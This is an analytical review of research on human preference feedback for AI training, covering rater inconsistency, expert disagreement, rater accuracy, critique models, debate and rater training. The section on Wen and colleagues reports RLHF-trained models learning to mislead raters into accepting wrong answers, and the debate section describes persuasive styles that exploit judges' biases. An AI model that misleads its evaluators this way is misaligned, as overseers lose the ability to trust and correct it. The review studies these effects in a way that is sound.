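The paper's wording test uses PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Seven pairs of requests were similar enough to compare. One person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

Across all seven pairs, 240 of 673 ratings (36%) differed by at least 15 points. But the researchers considered only three of the pairs equivalent. They expected a difference in the other four, for instance because one request described cruelty to an animal in more graphic detail. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases people rated the worse request clearly higher, as the researchers thought they should.

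The three equivalent pairs are a better test. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, and by no more than 15 in 70.8%. But the paired requests may have differed in more than wording. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and raters on average scored the first reactor request 15 points higher than the second. The first mentioned ignoring alarms and the second maximising power output, so some raters may have seen a more reckless purpose in the first. That might explain a moderate gap, but is unlikely to explain one of 100 points.

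### The harm labels that flipped

The paper's most quoted result is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. This analysis measures inconsistency differently, without using repeated ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each theme, they divided how much a rater's scores varied within it by how much her scores varied in random groups of requests she had rated. A ratio near 1 means her scores vary about as much within the theme as in a random group, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

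But requests on one theme can differ a great deal in how harmful they are, and the measure can't distinguish a rater who sees those differences from one who has no view. Suppose a rater gives four privacy requests 80 points each. Her scores have no spread, so she looks perfectly consistent. A second rater gives them 10, 40, 70 and 100 because one is a harmless question and another would help a stalker. If her scores for other requests vary just as much, her ratio is 1, and she looks as if she had answered at random.

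Raters with low ratios also judged requests 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency goes with leniency, but people who consider almost everything in a theme harmful may also have less spread in their ratings. In either case, removing the half with high ratios leaves a stricter panel, which will change the label of requests near the cut-off of 50.

The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority label. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the low-ratio half flipped 17 prompts, and drawing only from the high-ratio half flipped 11. The headline 18.6% is hard to match to these counts, since 17 is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while the two counts together are 18.6% of about 150. More importantly, keeping only the "bad" raters also changed labels, so the flips alone don't show that inconsistency was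 responsible. Showing that would require a comparison with a random half of the raters, or with a half chosen only for strictness. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

A statistical model estimates that differences between themes account for about half the variation in the ratio and stable differences between raters for only about 11%, with the rest unexplained. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio. Because the ratio measures spread rather than consistency, these results are weaker evidence than they appear against the idea that some people are simply consistent raters.

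The paper's practical advice is still sound despite these problems. It recommends showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between, and a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If a rater's true rate of making the same choice again is 70%, an estimate from 20 repeats will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. That may be accurate enough to identify someone who clicks at random, but not to rank ordinary raters. In the paper's costing example, each rater judges 2,000 items and sees 100 of them again, which halves the error and adds only 5% to the cost.

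### Tired and distressed raters

A rater's state might also affect her judgement. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that people under sustained strain come to favour answers that immediately comfort and validate them over answers that move on to practical help. The strain could come from reading prompts about abuse or suicide, or carry over from other work such as content moderation.

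They argue that if a fraction f of judgements comes from raters in such a state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall rate of choosing it rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which adds about 0.12 to the score difference a reward model learns. Adding raters who work under the same conditions won't remove this shift.

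The paper contains no data from raters. It offers a hypothesis, predictions and a plan for an audit, and its values for f and δ are illustrative. The evidence that rating work causes strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the paper describes direct evidence about preference comparisons as limited. The planned pilot would compare three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, to see whether the paper's measures of emotional style work, and it wouldn't involve raters either.

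Testing the hypothesis would require records that companies keep private, showing who judged what, in what order and after how much distressing material. Repeating an item later in the same shift could easily miss the effect, because the rater would be in much the same state both times. Ordinary tiredness may be a milder problem if it only causes random slips, but checking this would also require data on how judgements change over a working day.

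### Three psychiatrists

Expertise and preparation may not be enough to make psychiatrists agree when they judge answers about mental health. Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users that varied in severity and in how openly the user described the problem. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, answered each one. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through a detailed rubric, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. Each then worked alone, without knowing which model had written what, and scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm.

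The reliability of a single rater was poor on every factor by a common guideline, which sets the cutoff at an intraclass correlation of 0.40. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly an answer conveys the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening. With all factors pooled, only about 27% of the variation in scores came from the answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to between 0.223 and 0.556. Excellent reliability starts at 0.75 under the same guideline. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, reaching that level would take 8 such psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries.

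The disagreement was smaller in points than these coefficients suggest. The average deviation between the psychiatrists' scores was around half a point on the five-point scale. Reliability depends on how much the outputs differ, so it can be low for a set of similar answers even when raters' scores are rarely far apart.

Disagreement was greater on some of the most dangerous subjects. The average deviation was 0.60 for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, against 0.46 for attention-deficit disorder. The gap between suicide and attention-deficit disorder is probably not due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points and could plausibly be as small as 0.02. Jafari and colleagues say disagreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, although their own results show slightly more for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations. They suspect that the psychiatrists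 tolerated different levels of risk and disagreed about how firmly an AI should direct someone in danger.

Interviews after the rating showed that the experts had different concerns. Expert A first checked whether an answer could hurt someone and was fairly content if it couldn't. Expert B worried about answers so cold that the user would close the chat and not try again. Expert C stressed that a good answer in one culture might be wrong in another, and was the strictest of the three overall.

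The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries. Expert C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional, so 332 of the 360 answers got a 2. Expert A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. A's scores for boundaries averaged 3.8, and C's averaged 2.1. Expert B said that there is no equivalent of a blood test for judging whether a response is good. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held different clinical philosophies and that more calibration might only make them conform.

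The interviews make this explanation plausible, but a panel of three is too small to establish it. Each philosophy was held by only one expert, so the study can't separate the effect of a philosophy from that of a personal habit of marking high or low. The experts also explained their scores after they had finished, and people can find good reasons for scores they gave on other grounds. Since nobody scored an answer twice, we don't know how much of the disagreement was noise. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge the small panel and the lack of repeat scoring, and call the study an existence proof that needs replication.

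Two of the supporting arguments are weaker than they look. The researchers point out that C gave a 2 for boundaries in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, so C's score hardly depended on A's. They also find it coherent that C, the strictest rater on quality, gave the highest scores for potential harm. This is coherent only if a high score means more harm, and they describe 5 as the best score on every factor in the rubric. If that includes harm, C considered the answers less harmful than the other raters did.

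The dispute over boundaries may also be easier to settle than the researchers suggest. A and C would presumably agree about whether an answer says that it comes from an AI, since that is a question of fact. Whether it should say so is a question of values, but a single line in the rubric could settle that for scoring, and a psychiatrist can apply a rule that she wouldn't have chosen herself. The two experts would still disagree about good care, but the developer would know what a score of 2 meant and would have to take responsibility for the rule.

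### Telling error from a difference of values

A developer can go some way towards separating noise from lasting differences by collecting both overlaps and repeats. Suppose that, if asked many times, one rater would pick answer A with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂. Each contradicts herself with probability 2p(1 − p). Subtract the average of these two rates from the rate at which the raters disagree with each other, and what remains is

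(p₁ − p₂)²

If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.5, for example, the raters disagree with each other 50% of the time and with themselves 34% of the time on average. The difference between these rates, 16%, is the square of the difference between p₁ and p₂. If the two rates are equal, the raters have the same preferences and disagree only because each is inconsistent. The calculation assumes that a rater has forgotten her first answer when she judges the same item again. If she remembers it, she will look more consistent than she is. Jafari and colleagues had different raters judge the same items but had no rater judge an item twice, while PRISM has some repeat judgements by the same rater and few items judged by more than one rater.

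A lasting difference between two raters may not reflect different values. One rater may regularly miss wrong doses in medical answers or be taken in by a confident tone. To find the cause, the developer can give both raters the same information and see whether they still disagree. If one of them changes her mind once somebody points out the wrong dose, she had made an error. If they agree once the developer defines "helpful", the question was unclear. If they know the same facts, understand the question in the same way and still disagree, the most likely explanation is a difference in values or taste. Many disagreements have more than one cause. Two raters may differ over a refusal partly because they disagree about how dangerous the information is, which is a matter of fact, and partly because they would accept different amounts of risk.

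Disagreement caused by errors calls for training, better information or less weight on the raters who make them, but when raters' values differ, somebody has to choose which values to use. Averaging a 4 from Expert A and a 2 from Expert C gives a 3, and a model trained on that score learns a compromise that neither expert would defend. Jafari and colleagues suggest having experts declare their approach before they start, keeping the scores separate by approach, and treating strong disagreement as a sign that a case needs human oversight.

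Agreement also can't show that raters are skilled. Using the same rule for boundaries, Expert C would probably give very similar scores a month later, and any colleague who adopted the rule would agree with C almost perfectly, but the rule barely distinguishes one answer from another. A rater who notices a mistake that everyone else missed also lowers the agreement rate.

The psychiatrists did differ in ways that look stable. Expert A's scores averaged 4.19 and Expert C's 3.64, and A gave the higher score three and a half times as often as C did, so C was the stricter rater. To find out whether one of them was the better judge, we would need answers whose quality someone had established in another way.

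## How often raters are right when the answer is known

Researchers have measured raters' accuracy with answer keys made from reading questions, program tests, detective stories and errors that they planted themselves.

### Checking answers against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters two tasks. For the reading task, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 if they chose correctly and $1.50 if they didn't. The answer key came from people who had answered the same questions without a time limit. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their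 own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem. Problems had an average of 34 tests.

Raters judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the reading model on people's judgements of similar answers and another on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' replies. They had too few human judgements of programs, so they used an automatic check that imitated how their raters tested code.

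| Task and source of approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, imitation of raters' tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. False acceptance rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, while the models hardly became more accurate. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the rise. Raters didn't put in less effort either. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers instead of approval, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

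In the worst case, raters were wrong on 58.5% of questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance. The three-minute limit probably accounts for some of these errors, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), which most people need about 15 minutes to read. In three minutes a rater can only search for the relevant lines. But giving more time to the people who supply the training data may not be enough. The people whose judgements were used for the first row of the table had no time limit, and false acceptance still rose about as much as it did with Chatbot Arena. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

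### Tone, length and speaking order

Raters may miss errors because they judge by something easier to see. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether assertive tone and complex language have this effect. They instructed language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides that sounded confident, hesitant, simple or complex. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions marked the outputs for factual and other errors. The researchers checked 300 outputs for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

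The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. The hesitant answers are stronger evidence that tone matters. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in them than in ordinary answers, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex answers also contained fewer factual errors, but the crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed. The researchers made the answer key knowing what they hoped to test, and they acknowledge that it isn't strictly unbiased.

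Careful raters can still be inaccurate. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different request. Raters scored these lower than the answer beside them more than 97% of the time, so nearly all were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors in the misplaced answers, even though whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the question it appears under. The researchers suspect raters form a first impression and then find errors to match it. They think precise instructions, examples and training could partly correct this.

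*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) has a firmer answer key, because it used detective stories in which the author had settled who was guilty. Each of 369 people read one debate, in which two AI debaters used the same facts to accuse different suspects. The session took about 15 minutes, and participants earned a bonus for naming the culprit. In most debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a known bias, such as a preference for longer arguments or professional jargon. The researchers gave this style to the right and wrong sides equally often. On average, it moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2.

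The evidence on length alone is weaker. Longer arguments moved verdicts by 11.1 points, but the plausible range runs from −0.8 to 22.3, so the effect could be zero. The longer arguments also contained an extra reason, and judges may have responded to that reason instead of the length.

Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had put none of them off. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of styles that had already persuaded an AI judge, and an average long-winded argument might have a smaller effect. But training on human verdicts would also select whatever persuades, so the selected cases may be the relevant ones for a developer who plans to train on debates.

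Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, whatever the style, so the first two stories may have been easier to judge. If the two orders were about equally common, as planned, overall accuracy was about 52%, barely better than guessing.

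Noticing a manipulative style might protect a judge. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used such a style agreed with that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after people had given their verdicts. Someone who has just rejected an argument may be more willing to call it biased, so the result doesn't show that teaching people to notice these styles would make them more accurate.

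### People who recognise AI writing

The largest differences between people come from a narrower task, judging whether a human or an AI model wrote an article. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested this with articles of up to 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and models wrote the other half from the same headlines. Raters had about a week for each batch of 60 and never learned which ones they had got wrong.

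Four people who didn't use language models for writing did about as well as chance on the first batch of articles. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, with an average confidence of 4 out of 5. Five people who often used language models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones. These five judged 300 articles in total, and their majority vote was wrong on one.

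No single member of the panel was that good; the five were each right on between 79% and 96% of the articles. If they had erred independently at the rates they showed in each batch, the majority would have been wrong on one or two articles, which is about what happened. Their errors may have been independent because they looked for different things. For example, one watched for names that models overuse, while another checked whether the quotations sounded natural. Russell and colleagues suggest teaching all of them the full set of clues, which might improve each rater but could also make their mistakes more alike.

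The title implies that people become good at this through frequent use, but Russell and colleagues chose their experts in a way that doesn't rule out other explanations. One person in a pilot group of five did extremely well. To find others, they recruited ten freelancers with a similar background, who all wrote or edited professionally and often used language models. Five passed a test of five difficult articles, and four of those then got at least 54 of the first 60 right and joined the panel, so six of the ten frequent users failed to qualify. The test was also crude, since someone who is right 80% of the time on such articles would fail it about a quarter of the time.

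The five raters were chosen for their scores on the first batch, so those scores were bound to be high. The other 240 articles are a fairer test, and the five averaged about 90% on them, down from 95% on the first batch. Luck can't explain that, so they had a stable ability. It is less clear whether they acquired it by practice. Nobody can learn which words a model overuses without reading its output, so some exposure is probably necessary. But one of the four unsuccessful raters used language models every day, just not for writing, and good readers may be more likely to become editors. To separate practice from self-selection, researchers would have to teach people to detect AI text and compare them with similar people who had no lessons.

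The ability can also depend on how particular models write. One of the five raters was right on at least 90% of the articles in each of the first three batches. Then Russell and colleagues switched to a newer OpenAI model, o1-pro, and this rater flagged only 17% of the AI articles. In the last batch, where the model was instructed to sound human, the rater flagged none. The rater had come to treat informal wording as a sign of a human author, which no longer worked. The other four raters coped with the new model.

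### Critiques written by a model

If raters miss errors on their own, a developer can give them a model that points out possible faults. Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques in 2022. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to more realistic work with CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviewed computer code.

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code from ChatGPT and describe each one, so that the errors were known. Other contractors then reviewed the code. They typically had five years' experience with Python, spent about fifty minutes on each piece, and could run the code and consult reference manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. The models did better even though the people planting bugs had generally checked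 that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts, which should have put the models at a disadvantage.

McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews. Some reviewers also didn't know a particular software library, and some bugs were hard to find. If short reviews were the main cause, better instructions or habits might help even if reviewers learned nothing new about programming, but the researchers did not test this. They are confident that some people could outperform the models.

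Reviewers who started from a CriticGPT draft wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone. They also reported more trivial faults and more bugs that didn't exist, although fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's, and they contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

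McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem and a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, the contractor lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison probably overstates the value of the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which the model had reported a problem. There was also no answer key, so some contractors may have accepted a wrong criticism.

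The researchers did not train a new model on the assisted judgements. They assume that catching more bugs would produce a better model, but warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases that all the raters using it might share.

### One adviser or two debaters

A single AI adviser can make people less accurate if it argues for the wrong answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two models, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with one adviser, with 448 sessions of each kind. The debates raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for people sceptical of those views.

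Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with questions about little-known technologies. Judges were right 51.3% of the time before talking to one adviser and 48.8% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers assigned the adviser to argue for the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others. If it argued for each equally often, a judge who always believed it would be right half the time, which is roughly how often these judges were right. Judges whose adviser is usually right could reach high accuracy by always believing it, but they would be no better at judging and would accept its answer even when it was wrong.

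The gain from debate in that experiment, from 41.3% to 57.6%, is also less impressive than it looks. If debate had only persuaded the judges to abandon their beliefs and guess, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, and that rise is more than half of the gain. The COVID-19 result is harder to explain this way, because those judges began well above 50% and still improved.

Combining judges' votes helped more than having judges discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues counted votes in small groups, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate with one another for three to ten minutes, and accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussion with two AI models raised accuracy by about three points, too little to distinguish from chance.

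According to Carro and colleagues, earlier results on debate were mixed. In some experiments, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but short debates without full access to the information did not help. The benefit may therefore depend on whether the debaters can give the judge relevant facts. If so, such a test measures more than the rater's skill.

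### Judging work that the rater could not have done

Developers rely on human feedback partly because judging an answer is usually faster and easier than writing one. But people who could do the work themselves may still overlook errors in it. McAleese and colleagues' reviewers missed many bugs in short programs, even though they were experienced programmers with plenty of time. Carro and colleagues' non-specialists did little better than chance even when shown both sides of the argument.

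Neither experiment shows how much less accurate raters are when they can't solve the problem themselves. Researchers could measure this by asking programmers to attempt each problem before judging a solution to it, then comparing their accuracy on the problems they solved with their accuracy on the rest. If programmers judged well even on problems they had failed to solve, that would be good evidence that judging is a skill separate from knowing the subject.

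Such tests become harder to build as models improve, because someone has to establish the right answers. Wen and colleagues could use readers with unlimited time as their answer key because a patient reader can find the answer in the passage. More time doesn't help with a question that no expert can answer. Automatic tests can check a program that nobody fully understands, but only on the cases someone thought to include.

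A collection of errors from real use also makes raters look better than they are, because it can't contain an error that every rater missed. McAleese and colleagues found that people spotted bugs that raters had already caught in ChatGPT's answers more easily than planted ones. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, errors that every rater misses will probably make up a larger share of the total.

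Developers can still plant errors in work that they can't fully check. A developer who changes a plus to a minus in a long calculation knows that line is wrong, and can count how many raters notice. But if a rater objects to a different line, the developer may not know whether that line is wrong too. Planted errors therefore show how often raters miss errors, but not how often they report errors that aren't there. Planted errors may also differ from the ones a model makes on its own, so a rater who is good at finding one kind may miss the other.

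## Experiments that train people to give feedback to machines

Training experiments could show whether people can learn to recognise AI writing as well as the five frequent users did. Researchers have run few such experiments with raters, and the most detailed ones used simple computer games instead of written answers.

### Short lessons in spotting machine text

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tried to teach people to tell human writing from that of GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each read five passages of a little over 100 words from stories, local news or recipes. Without training, they identified the source correctly 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing.

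The researchers then repeated the task with new workers, who had a short lesson first. Some read advice to look for repetition and false statements, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Others practised on three passages and saw the right answer and an explanation after each guess. A final group did the same practice with pairs of passages, one written by a person and one by GPT-3. Each group had 390 people.

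Accuracy was 52% after the written advice, 53% after the pairs and 55% after the single practice passages. Only the last gain was statistically significant. It came to 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, none of them conclusive by itself. Clark and colleagues conclude that no lesson helped reliably across all kinds of text. But each kind of text had only a third of the participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in any one of them.

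The practice passages had a clearer effect on what people looked at. In a sample of their explanations, the share of comments about content rose from 25% to 50%. People also became more confident, choosing "definitely" for about 65% of passages, up from 50%. Their accuracy rose by only five points, so their calibration probably got worse.

The untrained group came from an earlier round of the study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to training. GPT-3 is also long out of date. The three practice passages take only a few minutes, and the frequent users had read far more model output than that. Clark and colleagues also tried a more demanding lesson, in which people rewrote machine text to sound human, but dropped it because fewer than 30% of the workers stayed with it.

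### What a choice between two paths means

A rater who sees a difference between two options still has to choose one, and the learning algorithm relies on an assumption about how she chooses. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could teach people to choose in the way an algorithm assumes. Participants watched a delivery van take two short paths across a grid and said which path was better.

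The most common assumption is that people prefer the path that has collected more points so far, which researchers call its partial return. A rival assumption is that people prefer the path with less *regret*, meaning that its decisions fall less far short of the best possible ones:

regret = best possible total from the start − (score so far + best possible further score)

Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 point and reaching the goal adds 50. The van starts four squares west of the goal. On path A, it moves three squares east, towards the goal, and collects no coins. On path B, it moves three squares west and collects two coins, which then disappear.

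| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Score so far | −3 | −3 + 2 = −1 |
| Moves still needed to reach the goal | 1 | 7 |
| Best possible further score | 50 − 1 = 49 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
| Best possible final score | 46 | 42 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

B's score so far is two points higher than A's, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% chance that a person prefers B. But A has four points less regret, and the same formula applied to regret gives a 98% chance that the person prefers A.

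Suppose she picks A. An algorithm that assumes she judges by regret learns that she wants the van to reach the goal. An algorithm that assumes she judges by the score so far learns that coins are bad, because nothing else would account for her preferring three empty squares to three squares with two coins. That conclusion is false, even though the rater made no mistake.

In most language model training, raters judge complete answers and the algorithm treats each answer as a single step, so the two assumptions make little difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the assumptions to matter more when people judge tasks with many steps. Their experiments did not involve language models.

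### Showing, teaching and rewording

The researchers first taught every participant how the game awards points. Because the researchers knew the point values, they could calculate which path each rule favours and count how often people chose it. This count measures how closely people followed the rule, not how accurate their choices were. To test whether the choices were useful, they also trained a reward function on them, worked out the best way to drive under that function, and checked how well such driving scored in the real game.

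Researchers tried three interventions. The simplest was to show people a number for each path, either its score so far or its regret, without telling them to use it. In this experiment, 39 people saw the score, 43 saw the regret and 42 saw neither, and each judged 35 to 50 pairs of paths. The experiment was only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know what people want and wouldn't need their feedback.

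Next, the researchers taught people to work out the number themselves. Ten people learned to use the score so far, ten learned to use regret and ten learned neither. The first two groups began by calculating their quantity for several paths and checking their results against the right answers. They then saw a worked example of how to use it to choose, and practised on 12 pairs with feedback. Halfway through the practice, the researchers also told them how not to choose. The score group, for instance, was told to ignore how well the van might do later. Everyone then judged 50 new pairs without feedback.

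The third intervention changed only the question. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which points towards the score so far. The remaining nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which points towards regret.

| Intervention | Rule | Choices that matched the rule, without → with the intervention | Learned reward |
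|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Score so far | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Showing the number | Regret | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Teaching the rule | Score so far | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Teaching the rule | Regret | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
| Rewording the question | Score so far | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |

Showing and teaching both made people's judgements conform more closely to either rule. Rewording the question helped only with the rule based on the score so far, and by about half as much as teaching did.

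In all three experiments, people who had no intervention gave judgements that were closer to regret than to score so far. They seem to judge a path partly by where it is heading, even when nobody asks them to. A developer could therefore get some of the benefit without changing how raters judge, by having the algorithm assume that they judge by regret. But regret is harder to compute, because the algorithm has to keep estimating the best possible route while it is still learning what the person values.

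The effect of teaching is less certain than the table suggests, because the trained groups also got a different question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while people trained on the score so far had to say which path had the highest score so far. People can answer that second question by adding up points, and might have done so nearly as well without the training. Separating the two effects would require a group that got the new question but no training.

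The groups were also small, with only ten people in each. The researchers report that both gains from teaching are statistically significant, but their tests treat the roughly 500 choices in each group as independent, even though each person made about 50 of them. If people's underlying tendency to follow a rule varies with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, an experiment of this size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 13 points or more. The 22-point gain for score so far is well above that threshold, but the 7-point gain for regret is below it.

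The researchers also removed 33 of 60 people from the analysis of the rewording experiment and 19 of 49 from that of the teaching experiment, because they failed a comprehension test or preferred a path that ended in disaster. In the teaching experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from the control group and nine of 19 from the score group, but only one of 11 from the regret group. The regret course may therefore have also taught people the game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that if better understanding explained their results, the same group's choices would fit both rules best, whereas the group taught each rule fitted it best. This is a good reason to think that the courses did more than explain the game, but better understanding could still account for part of the gain.

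### Better labels and a worse reward

People followed the rule well after learning to use the score so far, but the reward function trained on their choices did worse than the one trained on the control group's choices. The paper concludes that every training intervention improved the learned reward function, but its summary table marks this one as a failure.

The likely cause is that the choices didn't contain all the information the algorithm needed. Suppose an algorithm wrongly adds 1 point for each move instead of subtracting 1. Each move then scores two points too many, and every three-move path scores six too many. When people compare two such paths, the difference between the scores stays the same, and so does the predicted choice. No number of these comparisons can correct the mistake. But with this scoring, a van would do best by driving around forever and never making its delivery.

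A comparison can expose the mistake only if one path ends early, because the two paths then have different numbers of moves. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included such a path, because the researchers had generated the paths at random to imitate realistic data collection. When they added 50 artificial pairs in which one path reached the goal early, and labelled them exactly according to the rule, the learned reward produced good driving more often for every group. So at least part of the problem was the choice of pairs, which better raters could not have fixed.

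The groups also judged different mixes of pairs, which weakens the evidence that showing people the numbers improved the learned reward. Pairs in which one path ended early made up 46% of the data from the group that saw the score so far and 41% from the group that saw the regret, but only 21% from the control group. The algorithm may have learned more from the first two groups partly because they judged more informative pairs.

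The results for the learned reward are also less certain than those for the choices, because the researchers compared curves by eye and didn't test whether the differences could be due to chance. In the rewording experiment, the question about decision-making produced a better reward even though people's choices matched the regret rule slightly less often. Either the question improved the choices in a way the matching rate doesn't capture, or the better reward is due to chance.

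### Carrying the rule to a new game

A developer can't train raters on the values she hopes to learn from them, so training is useful only if people can apply it to something new. The researchers taught ten people each rule in the van game, then introduced a game with different costs and rewards, in which a spaceship flies to Earth. Ten others learned both games without being taught either rule.

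Training in the score rule carried over to the new game, where the rule matched 86.3% of choices, compared with 60.0% in the control group. Training in the regret rule made no difference, as that rule matched 72.6% of choices after training and 72.9% without it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were worn out. Learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game is a lot of work. On a seven-point scale where 1 meant that focusing was "very easy", the regret group averaged 2.4 and the score group 1.2, so the regret group had more trouble focusing but still didn't find it very hard. They also rated their own ability to work out the quantity lower, at 4.6 against 6.0. Another possible explanation is that working out the best possible route in an unfamiliar game is difficult even for people who are rested. Testing people on the new game the next day would help to distinguish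 these explanations.

The researchers also note that the control group already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic, since people seem to do this naturally, but they haven't tested this approach.

The successful transfer is encouraging, but it is not yet evidence that judgement transfers. Participants learned the new game's points before they judged anything and were again asked which path had the higher score so far, so they had to do the same sum with new numbers. A rater who moves from judging medical answers to judging legal ones has no table of points to add up.

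### Does training reveal what people want?

One might object that this kind of training makes people agree with the algorithm without revealing what they want. If a developer tells raters to choose the path with the higher score so far, their choices will fit an algorithm that assumes people choose that way, whatever the raters think of the paths.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. Someone who learns to report a temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit doesn't feel any warmer, but the thermostat can now use the number. They add that no interface is neutral, because any question a developer shows raters influences their answers, whether or not she means it to. They also argue that even a perfect model of how people naturally choose might be too difficult for an algorithm to use, in which case it could be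 better to ask people to choose differently.

This reply works well when a person knows what she values and only has to translate it for the machine, as in these experiments. But the researchers had told participants what every coin, move and sheep was worth, so the experiments couldn't show whether training overrides a person's own view.

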